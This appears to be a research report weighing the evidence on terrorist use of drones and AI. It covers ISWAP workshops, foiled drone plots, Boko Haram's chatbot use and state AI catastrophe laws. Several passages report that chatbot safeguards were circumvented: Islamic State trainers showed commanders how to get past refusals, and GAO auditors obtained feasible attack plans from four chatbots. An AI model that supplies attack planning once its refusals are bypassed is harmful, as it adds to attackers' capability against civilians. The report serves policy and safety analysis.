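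The workshops date back to 2013, when insurgents raided a technical college in the town of Bama and took its equipment. ISWAP later set up purpose-built workshops on islands in Lake Chad. No foreign state sponsors the group, but the wider Islamic State network supplies money and technical guidance. UN experts reported in 2025 that the network had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its affiliates in the region.

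"Commercial scale" production is hard to reconcile with the 15 attacks that ACLED attributes to ISWAP since 2024. Some of the group's drones fly surveillance instead, and the count may miss strikes during battles, but 15 recorded attacks in almost two years have not yet changed much. When ISWAP attacked four Nigerian positions at once in October 2025, with armed drones in support, it killed five soldiers and lost 50 of its own fighters. The analyst Foucher told DW that the group's armed drones were "very symbolic" and not a game-changer. Adebayo takes them more seriously because the state no longer has a monopoly on air attacks.

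### How much of this involved AI?

None of these counts separates attacks by how the drone was controlled, so nobody can calculate the share that used autonomy. That share would also depend on which software tasks count as autonomy.

A consumer quadcopter holds itself steady in the wind, which is a large part of why an untrained person can fly one. If this automation counted as AI, AI would have played a part in most of these attacks. But a human still watches the camera feed and decides where the drone goes. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe the style of drone warfare that spread from Ukraine to West Africa as the work of remote pilots.

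Some long-range drones, including Iranian types that the Houthis have used, navigate by themselves to coordinates entered before launch. They need no learned model and can't recognise what they are about to hit.

Autonomous targeting is the kind of autonomy that would matter most for AI misuse. Software finds the target in the camera image, or tracks it after a pilot has selected it. ADF states that terrorist groups have used AI-powered drones that located and attacked targets without an operator "in some recent attacks", but it gives no date, place or group for any of them. The same article quotes two researchers on the Sahel, Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, as saying that greater onboard autonomy could emerge over time. NCITE's researchers likewise described AI-enabled autonomy as a future gain for the cartels. The institute's study of ISWAP found the use of frontier AI unconfirmed,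 although "frontier AI" more naturally refers to chatbots and planning tools than to targeting software.

How armed groups respond to jamming is better evidence than any of these statements. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that found its own target would keep going. In Myanmar, ACLED reports, the resistance's commercial drones cannot get past the army's jammers, and one small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to them. Groups with more money have turned to drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre. The FLA has acquired some, according to Lawfare, and Mexico's Jalisco cartel has experimented with them. These drones resist jamming but still have a human pilot, so the groups have got around jamming without AI.

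The share of past attacks that used autonomous targeting is therefore probably very small, but it may not be zero. Video of a strike looks much the same whether a person or a program steered the drone in the last few seconds, so investigators would often need the wreckage to tell. The technology exists, and groups that copy Ukrainian methods have a reason to want it.

### What Ukraine shows, and what a small group would lack

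In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine released dozens of small drones from trucks hidden near airbases deep inside Russia, including Belaya Air Base in Siberia. Swissinfo cites a senior NATO official's estimate that the drones damaged about 40 aircraft and destroyed 10 to 13. The operation used largely commercial hardware. Remote pilots steered using the drones' cameras, and in some cases targeting software completed the flight.

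Spiderweb is the strongest demonstration so far that cheap drones can do enormous damage far from any front line. It also shows AI in a supporting role, as a backup in case the connection was lost. It is weaker evidence about mass killing, because the targets were parked aircraft, which are fragile, full of fuel and, unlike people, unable to take cover.

Getting the parts was easier than preparing the attack. Ukraine's president said preparations took more than a year and a half. His intelligence service had to learn where the aircraft stood, move the drones across a hostile country undetected and have trained pilots ready at the same moment. Ukraine also had a wartime industry behind it and could absorb far more failures than any insurgency. Vision of Humanity cites estimates that the country was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

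The nearest equivalent to Spiderweb by a non-state force in these records is a raid in Myanmar. On 11 November 2024, resistance groups sent 24 drones against two military bases at Meiktila and damaged two aircraft and two weapons factories. ACLED reports that the planning took nearly a year and that the groups lost a dozen drones in the trials and the raid. The groups had specialised drone units and places to practise. A small cell in a peaceful country would have to test its drones where neighbours could hear them, and one arrest could end the plot. But it could attempt a much simpler attack on an unprotected place, which would need neither Spiderweb's reach nor its secrecy.

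Armed groups can also lose a capability they have gained. Myanmar's resistance had a clear lead in drones until the army bought better jammers and asked China to block the export of parts. The price of an agricultural drone suitable for combat rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250, and the resistance's drone strikes began to decline in late 2024.

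## What evidence shows that anyone intends such misuse?

A group that has attacked with drones has already shown its intent. When people have not yet attacked, analysts have to infer their intent from what they build, buy, say and ask for. DHS ties intent to a particular kind of attack, but much of the evidence shows a wish to kill and no interest in robots.

A reasonable way to rank the evidence is by what it cost the person who left it. Building an armed drone takes money and time and risks a long prison sentence, while praising drone attacks online takes a minute. By that test, the ranking is roughly as follows, strongest first:

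| Evidence | Why it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Foiled plots, especially those that end in a conviction | Somebody chose a target and a method and began to act | The plan may have been hopeless, or undercover officers may have helped it along |
| Purchases and training | They cost money and carry some risk | Most machines and courses have innocent uses |
| Testimony from former members | It covers private decisions that outsiders could not observe | Witnesses may exaggerate, protect themselves or repeat hearsay |
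| AI companies' reports of banned users | They record what people asked for at the time | Testers, novelists and curious people ask similar questions |
| Instructions and propaganda | They show what the publisher wants others to do | Few readers act on them |

The order can change from case to case. Detailed testimony that several people confirm independently is worth more than a receipt for one drone.

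### Drone plots outside war zones

In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) write that the number of violent plots involving drones has increased sharply over the past five years. They give no yearly totals, so the brief doesn't show how steep the rise was. Their recent examples of plots by domestic extremists include two in the United States in 2024 and one in Belgium in October 2025. A month later, Australian police arrested seven people who had explosive material, homemade guns and a bomb mounted on a drone.

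The brief also cites hundreds of unexplained drone flights, including about 350 over roughly 100 US military installations in 2024. Investigators could not identify the operators, and Paterson and Khalil acknowledge that such cases have no clear link to extremism.

In *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Dass (2026) reviewed recent plots by lone attackers and small cells. He found that they increasingly intended to use drones, but that most of the plots had failed.

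Courts have convicted at least three people in such cases. In 2011, the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, an American who planned to fly three drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the US Capitol in support of al-Qaeda. Undercover agents had supplied the explosives, and he pleaded guilty the following year. In 2023, a British jury convicted Mohamed Al Bared, an engineering student who had built a prototype drone with a 3D printer and intended to send it to the Islamic State. In September 2025, an American named Philippi pleaded guilty to planning an attack on a power station in Tennessee. He was influenced by accelerationism, a far-right ideology whose followers aim to hasten the collapse of society. Agents arrested him as he was preparing to launch a drone carrying explosives.

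These cases are strong evidence of willingness to use a drone, but weaker evidence of capability. Nobody knows whether Ferdaus could have obtained explosives from anyone but the FBI. Al Bared could build a drone, but he meant other people to use it.

Police stopped most of the plots before a drone took off, so the failures are better evidence about policing than about drones. A plotter who has to buy parts, make a bomb and practise flying can attract attention at each step. The record also leaves out people who gave up before anyone noticed them. In two of Paterson and Khalil's cases, attackers did launch armed drones at a national leader. Defectors from the Venezuelan military did so in 2018 and Iraqi insurgents in 2021, and both leaders survived. These attackers probably had more experience and help than a lone extremist would have.

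A count of "plots involving drones" also combines plots to use a drone as a weapon with plots in which the attacker clearly intended to kill, but not with the drone. The man who murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used a drone to scout his targets, then killed with guns. Dass describes a member of the Michigan National Guard who, according to court documents, flew a drone over a military base where he planned a mass shooting.

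Neither review describes a plot in which AI software would have directed the drone. Paterson and Khalil say that AI-assisted navigation reduces the skill a pilot needs. But they consider 3D printing easier for extremists with few resources, because developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it.

They conclude that domestic extremists have intent, capability and opportunity. This is true of extremists taken together, but an attack needs all three in the same person or group. Philippi had the intent and a drone, but lost his opportunity when agents arrested him.

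Propaganda provides weaker evidence of intent. According to Dass, supporters of the Islamic State have circulated drone manuals on encrypted channels since April 2024, and the group released posters urging drone attacks on that year's Paris Olympics. He takes the manuals as a sign that the group wants lone attackers to use drones. This material is good evidence of what its publishers want, but it doesn't show how many readers agree. Police in Türkiye found manuals on bombs and drones in the possession of a 14-year-old boy, which shows that such material reaches people who might act on it, though having the manuals doesn't show that he planned an attack.

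### What former Boko Haram members said about AI

Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in summer 2025 and early 2026. Her full study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, came out in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people in north-east Nigeria. In the study, "Boko Haram" includes two rival factions, ISWAP and JAS.

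Published accounts give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. Juelich gives 2025 and 2026, as does Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), and Juelich's own dates are better evidence. The earlier years are probably those of the events that interviewees described. ADF reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, and ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* dates the AI use in the study mainly to that year. The testimony therefore mostly concerns models about two years older than the current ones.

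Former members said that both factions had set up dedicated AI teams, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools. They sent questions to a commander or the AI team, who consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and replied with advice. Islamic State operatives from abroad trained selected ISWAP commanders, supplied laptops and showed them how to get past the chatbots' refusals. One session was reportedly attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

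The groups asked AI about captured weapons, explosives, security and tactics, and used it to review attacks afterwards. ISWAP also asked how motorcycles could cross the trenches around army bases. One former fighter told the researcher, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The interviews with former Boko Haram members are strong evidence that the group wanted AI's help with killing people and spent money and effort to get it. But the AI acted almost entirely as an adviser. A commander asked a chatbot a question, and people carried out the attack. Some former members said they had used AI to make better armed drones, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions questions about explosives that drones deliver. Even in these cases, the AI gave advice about drones and did not control them. The interviews are not evidence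 that Boko Haram wants to use autonomous robots.

The study's strongest claim about drones is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. ASIS International quotes the study as saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", but HSToday reports that the study does not claim AI made possible any attacks that could not otherwise have happened. The two statements may be compatible if better recruitment, communications and supplies accounted for much of the improvement. ISWAP's first known armed drone attack came only in late December 2024, so people who left the group that year could hardly have seen a series of them. They may have been describing unrecorded attacks or repeating what others had told them.

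HSToday also notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' capabilities or test whether the same tricks would work against newer safeguards. One former fighter said the group once sent 200 men and lost 60, and later learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. A commander who had just lost 60 men might have reached that conclusion without AI. Finding out what the chatbot added would require a comparison with a similar unit that didn't have one.

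The 57 interviews also covered only 27 people, or about two interviews each. Repeat interviews help a researcher check whether a person's story is consistent but don't add witnesses. People who have left an armed group may also want to please an interviewer or play down their own part. However, members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. Juelich had worked on the case for almost a decade, as she says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), and had built up trust that few other researchers have.

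Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons in interviews. That is weak evidence of a plan, because saying so requires no commitment to act. ADF reports that neither faction has been able to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Chatbots in other plots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that have involved generative AI since the start of 2025. It analyses twelve plots in which chatbots supported the plotters. The review opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that the teenager had used AI in the potential planning, but they had not released details.

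The number of known plots involving chatbots will probably keep rising even if chatbots don't help the plotters. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more plotters will too, and investigators who know to look for chat records will find them more often. The count would be better evidence of a growing threat if the total number of plots rose with it, or if plotters who used AI got further than those who didn't.

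*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that AI is "unlikely to transform terrorism overnight". Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about new technology because a failed experiment can waste scarce money, expose members to surveillance and embarrass the organisation. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. According to the brief, AI will probably make less capable attackers modestly more competent, but it probably cannot replace trust, experience and nerve.

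This fits the Boko Haram interviews better than it may seem. In his editor's introduction to Juelich's article, Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the brief, described Boko Haram as having used AI to become deadlier. The brief also says that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already dangerous or a capable group already attacks often, and Boko Haram is such a group. The disagreement is mainly about how much AI helps, which neither work measures.

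*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, similarly concludes that AI makes research on targets more efficient, but that there is limited evidence of a significant gain in operational capability. The CSIS brief quotes this article on how speculative the worst cases are, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### The GAO tests: a plan without an attacker

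In spring 2026, government investigators posed as people planning an attack. *Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, states that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. Two of the plans involved a bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two targeted the power grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them each time with common techniques.

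One plan in four involved a drone, but that fraction does not estimate how often a terrorist would choose a drone or a chatbot would suggest one. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO selected two scenarios and assigned the chatbots to them at random. Only two chatbots got the power-grid scenario, and each produced a single plan.

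The tests show that the models' safeguards had a vulnerability and that a chatbot could supply part of an attacker's capability. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It says the information "wasn't new", but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. As in Project Fetch, saving time matters most to people who were held back by a lack of it. GAO's summary does not describe a comparison group working without AI.

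The tests provide no evidence of intent, because only auditors made the requests. Philippi wanted to attack a power station with a drone and reached the point of launch in 2024, but Dass does not mention any help from a chatbot. GAO obtained a plan for a similar attack, but the two cases involve different people, so together they don't show an attacker using a chatbot. A chatbot would make the difference only for someone who had Philippi's aims but lacked the knowledge to get as far as he did, and the tests can't measure how many such people there are.

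### What AI companies can see

Chatbot companies have records of what people asked, which could help show whether anyone intends such misuse. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with the police when it detects misuse. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards, a threat intelligence team and outside partners. Neither company said in its statement how many users it has banned for planning violence, or how many of those users were interested in robots or drones.

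A published count of banned users could still overstate or understate the number of malicious users. Some of GAO's accounts were suspended during the tests, so a company that didn't know who was behind them could have counted government auditors as malicious users. A Boko Haram AI team that asks questions on behalf of hundreds of fighters might appear as one account, or as several unrelated people if it switches accounts after each ban. Somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer would not appear in the count at all.

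A company also rarely learns whether a user meant what they wrote. Former Boko Haram members said they sometimes claimed to need information for a film, and a real screenwriter might send the same request. A record of a request becomes much stronger evidence when police can match it to a purchase, a target or a confession. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each have part of the relevant information, and she has proposed a centre where they could combine it.

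### Ground robots and self-driving vehicles

There is much less evidence of intent to misuse machines on the ground. The reviews by Paterson and Khalil, by Dass and by CSIS report no confirmed attack or serious plot with a humanoid, a robot dog or a self-driving vehicle. However, none of these reviews was designed to find such cases. The first two cover only drones, and the CSIS brief surveys terrorism and AI in general, so the lack of reported cases does not show that none exist.

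Works that mention self-driving vehicles discuss their misuse as a possibility, which is not evidence that attackers are interested in it. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* lists them among the delivery methods terrorists could theoretically innovate with. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says there is wide speculation about terrorist use of autonomous vehicles and drone swarms.

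The Combating Terrorism Center's article discusses two lists of qualities that make a technology attractive to terrorists, such as being cheap, reliable, simple to use, easy to conceal and widely available. Nobody has tested either list, but both fit the record fairly well. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap Swiss timer made to remind motorists about parking meters. Consumer drones also have most of the listed qualities. A humanoid robot is expensive, conspicuous and unreliable, so a violent person would have good reasons to prefer something else. Those reasons would weaken if robots became cheap and common.

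### What a lack of cases proves

Suppose somebody did make a thorough search and found nothing. Statistics gives a limit on what that would prove. If each of n independent and comparable trials has the same chance p of producing an attack, the chance of seeing no attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record a 5 per cent coincidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

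The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If no attacks occur, the bound is about 3 per cent after 100 trials and about 0.3 per cent after 1,000. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, because a true chance of zero would fit the same record.

Even if none of the ICCT's twelve plots involved a ground robot, the sample would be too small to rule out such robots appearing in one plot in five, because the exact upper bound would be 22 per cent. That bound also assumes the twelve plots are typical, but the ICCT picked them because they involved chatbots.

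A low upper bound on the attack rate can also allow many attacks once more robots are in use. If 20,000 humanoids had each worked for a year without being used in an attack, the bound would be 3/20,000, or 0.015 per cent per robot per year. With a million robots in use, that rate would allow up to 150 attacks a year.

Unreported cases raise the bound further. Police may keep a foiled plot quiet, and a deliberate collision may look like an accident. If the public hears about only a fraction d of cases, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). With 100 trials and a quarter of cases made public, it rises from 3 to 12 per cent. If nobody can estimate d, the record provides no useful bound.

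The shortage of machines reduces the number of real trials, because a plotter who could not have obtained a robot provides no evidence about whether plotters would use one. If only five of 100 plotters had access to a suitable robot, n is five, not 100, and the exact bound is 45 per cent.

Changing technology is the most serious problem, because the formula assumes that p, the chance of an attack in any one year, stays the same. After Hezbollah's attempt in 2006, seven calendar years passed without a recorded attack by an armed group's drones. At the end of 2013, the formula would have given an upper bound of 35 per cent on p. Such attacks then became routine as cheap consumer drones spread, so the bound was a bad forecast even though it fairly summarised the earlier years. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, but one success can inspire others.

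A similar calculation applies to intent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that some group is seriously planning an attack with a ground robot. If there were a 95 per cent chance that the public would have heard of such a plan by now, hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. If that chance were only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for drones, since police have uncovered drone plots in several countries, but few investigators have had a reason to look for plots involving ground robots.

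## What makes a scenario a mass-casualty scenario?

Doctors, legislators and AI companies set very different thresholds for a mass-casualty event or a catastrophe, from a handful of victims to thousands. In emergency medicine, the threshold depends on local capacity. The World Health Organization's 2007 guidelines define a mass-casualty incident as one that produces more patients at once than local resources can manage with routine procedures. If a drone injured ten people near a village clinic with one doctor, that would be a mass-casualty incident, but a large city might be able to treat the same ten patients without outside help.

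That definition helps a hospital decide when to ask for reinforcements, but it is less useful for comparing weapons, because the same attack can meet it in one place and not in another. Laws usually set a number. A 2012 US federal law defines a mass killing as three or more killings in a single incident, while recent state laws on advanced AI set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

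### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The governor signed it, the first such state law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold.

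New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two definitions identical. The states differ more on reporting deadlines, as developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

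Under both laws, the incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, in either case with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
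- evading the control of its developer or user.

Neither definition mentions robots. A physical attack with a robot could still qualify under the second item, but only if it met several conditions.

The robot would need a frontier model, which both laws define as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The software in a typical drone or self-driving car is too specialised to meet that definition, and the small action models that run on a consumer graphics card were almost certainly trained with far less computing power.

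The definition also requires the model to act with little human supervision. Someone who gave a robot one order and walked away might meet this condition, but someone who watched the camera feed and chose each victim would not, because they would be supervising. The more closely a person directs the attack, the less likely the definition is to cover it. This limit is reasonable in a law about the duties of AI developers, but it leaves out the remotely piloted drones that armed groups use.

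Murder and assault also depend on state of mind, so someone who hurts a stranger without realising it usually isn't guilty of either. Neither law specifies how these crimes apply to a model that carried out an innocent-sounding order without detecting the danger.

Hijacking could also qualify if a frontier model broke into a fleet of robots without human oversight and more than 50 people were hurt as a result. The model's conduct would be a cyberattack, whatever software the robots ran. A hack by a human who took advice from a chatbot would probably not qualify, because the human would be providing oversight.

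The duty to report incidents is broader in one respect, because it covers any death or bodily injury that results from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), with no minimum number of victims. A developer would have to report it if someone stole a model, ran it in a robot and injured one person. That provision would not apply if an ordinary paying customer used the model to cause the same injury.

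### Are robots on the risk lists?

Misuse of robots is not a listed catastrophic risk in the main company frameworks or in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI comes closest to explaining why, because it publishes its criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI most closely tracks capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

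- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the capability closely.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model reaches the level of severe harm.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using tools available around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

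Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Robots are not among them, nor are they on a second list of areas that need more research, which includes long-range autonomy and nuclear weapons.

Robot misuse meets some of the criteria fairly well. Researchers can measure whether a model will direct a robot to hurt someone, and the victims would feel the harm immediately. The severity criterion is harder to meet, because causing thousands of casualties would require a very large number of machines or a target that would cause exceptional destruction if attacked. A single armed drone also fails the "net new" test, since armed groups had such drones well before 2021. One person taking over 10,000 robots might pass it, because the test covers who could attack and at what cost, as well as the type of weapon.

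The lists could change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met that threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) sets no minimum number of casualties. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. It mentions robotics only under research, as one of the fields in which very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. That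 description would cover a state that suddenly had far better robots than its rivals, but not a person who misused one robot.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. It has no separate category for robots.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's voluntary code that applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. The code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It lists "capabilities to control physical systems" only as a possible source of risk, alongside abilities such as long-term planning. But companies that sign the code must also look for other risks to public safety, including major accidents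 and threats to infrastructure. A company that sold a model for controlling robots could therefore reasonably be expected to consider their misuse.

| Framework | Threshold | Where robots appear |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Not named; some attacks could qualify |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | On neither list |
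| Anthropic | No number; global or existential harm | As a field of research |
| EU code | No number; significant impact that can spread at scale | Control of physical systems is a source of risk |

Researchers have made similar choices. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack, and offers nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. It covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which it describes as the kinds that AI developers and government institutes already treat as a credible concern. One of its authors, Juelich, interviewed the former Boko Haram members, so a lack of contact with people who know how terrorists work does not explain the absence of robots.

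The agreement between these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors read one another's work. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework. The EU code's drafters took international approaches into account, and OpenAI (2026) then published a separate compliance framework that covers the same four risks as the code. The lists show what specialists in general-purpose AI worry about most, but they are not several independent studies that examined robots and dismissed them as a mass-casualty risk.

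### Questions that separate the scenarios

The published criteria suggest a more direct way to judge a robot scenario. The EU code looks for risks that spread widely, move faster than the response and let a few people do disproportionate harm, and OpenAI asks what is new. For physical machines, this comes down to five questions:

- Can one person direct many machines?
- Do the machines share a flaw or a control system?
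- How much harm can each machine do?
- How quickly can defenders respond?
- What does the machine add over a truck or a gun?

The number of machines matters because a large fleet can cause many casualties even if each machine is not very dangerous. Suppose each machine has a 1 per cent chance per minute of seriously injuring somebody, and never injures more than one person. On average, a thousand machines would injure ten people in the first minute and pass California's threshold in the sixth. If the operator took half an hour to stop them, they would injure about 260 people. Ten such machines could injure at most ten people, however slow the response.

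If a thousand machines share a flaw, a hijacker who can exploit it may need almost no extra work to take over each additional machine. Otherwise, the hijacker has to break into each one separately, and the effort grows with the size of the fleet. Attackers who buy their own machines don't need a flaw, but they have to pay for and hide every one.

Lone attackers have exceeded the 50-person threshold with ordinary weapons and without needing AI. In July 2016, a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, according to New Zealand's royal commission of inquiry.

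At Haugstvedt's average of 0.79 deaths per drone attack, it would take about 109 attacks to kill as many people as the Nice lorry attack did. But this understates how deadly drones are relative to vehicles, because it compares an average drone attack with one of the worst vehicle attacks on record, and most vehicle attacks kill far fewer people. It is fairer to compare the worst attacks of each kind. The attack at Homs killed at least 89 people, about as many as the Nice attack, but it reportedly involved missiles as well as drones.

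A machine may therefore add little to the number of people one attacker can kill in an afternoon, but it could do more to help the attacker escape and strike again. Police shot the Nice attacker dead and arrested the Christchurch gunman, so neither could attack again. Someone who sent a machine from a distance might get away, and the lower personal risk might make them willing to attack in the first place.

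### Four cases

| Case | Many machines? | Shared flaw? | Harm per machine | Response | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household robot assaults someone | No | Not needed | Usually one or two people | People in the room can flee or switch it off | Distance, perhaps anonymity |
| One armed drone | No | Not needed | Usually few deaths; more in a crowd | Often little warning | Range and a way over barriers |
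| One hijacked car | No | Possibly | Up to dozens in a dense crowd | Police, barriers, remote shutdown | The attacker need not be in the car |
| A fleet under one attacker | Yes | Yes, if hijacked | Can be low | Depends on stopping all of them | Scale beyond one person's reach |

An assault by a household robot is the clearest case of serious harm without mass casualties. The robot could kill its owner, but to cause mass casualties it would have to keep injuring people after everyone nearby had realised what it was doing. Current humanoids are too slow and clumsy for that to be likely. A fault that affected every robot of the same model would change the assessment, because the scenario would then involve a fleet.

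An attack with a single armed drone is closer to a borderline case. It could injure enough people to overwhelm a small hospital, which would meet the medical definition, but judging by past attacks, it would rarely cause close to 50 casualties. An analyst who calls every drone plot a mass-casualty plot is classifying plots by the harm the attacker might hope for rather than the harm such attacks usually cause.

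A single hijacked car could do as much harm as an ordinary car driven by a murderer, and probably less than a heavy lorry. Hijacking a car also takes technical skill that driving a rented one does not, so few attackers would probably choose it unless they badly wanted to avoid capture. Engineers would still worry about the incident, because the method used to hijack one car might work on thousands of others.

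The fleet scenario is the only one for which the answers to nearly all the questions are worrying. One attacker could do what previously required an organisation, and many small injuries could add up to a catastrophe. These answers concern how large an attack could be, not how likely it is.

### What a casualty threshold leaves out

A threshold based on one incident can exclude a great deal of violence. An attacker who killed one person a week for a year would kill 52 people, more than the number in California's law, but none of the killings would count as a catastrophe. The threshold would also exclude the cartel drone campaigns in Mexico meant to drive civilians from their homes.

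A casualty threshold can also miss assassinations. The drone attacks on the leaders of Venezuela in 2018 and Iraq in 2021 failed, but a successful one could have started a civil war even if it killed only one person. The threshold leaves out stalking too, which may involve no physical injury but is one of the misuses that would be easiest to carry out with current robots.

The companies reply that they deal with smaller harms elsewhere. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover lesser ones. Anthropic points to its usage policy. This division makes practical sense because a company may delay or withhold a model that crosses a catastrophic threshold, and it could hardly release anything useful if one possible assault were enough to cross it. Criminal law already covers stalking and murder, whatever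 tool the offender uses.

That reply is convincing only if the other safeguards work, and the refusal tests show that whether they work for robots depends heavily on the model. A casualty threshold is a sensible way to decide which risks justify exceptional measures such as stopping a release, but it is a poor guide to which robot crimes the public is most likely to suffer.

Legislators could close part of the gap without lowering the casualty threshold by adding up the casualties from one attacker, or from one flaw, over a year instead of counting each incident separately. A long campaign of small attacks would then count, and so would a defect that let many unconnected people misuse the same model of robot. Assassination and stalking would still be excluded, because their harm does not depend on how many people are hurt.

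## Could swarms, hijacked fleets or automated laboratories kill on that scale?

A single robot or small drone would rarely injure 50 people, so arguments that such machines could cause mass casualties mostly depend on an attacker using many of them. The attacker might launch thousands of cheap drones or hijack someone else's fleet. Chemical and biological weapons can kill many people without a robot, so the question for them is whether machines would make them easier to produce or deliver.

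### The argument of "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, a short film called *Slaughterbots* premiered at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter that finds and kills a chosen person. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones against the US Congress and university students in several countries. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the film with a production company, using money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. Russell (2022) recalls that many of his colleagues thought the sales pitch was real, while the Russian ambassador complained that the meeting was discussing science fiction.

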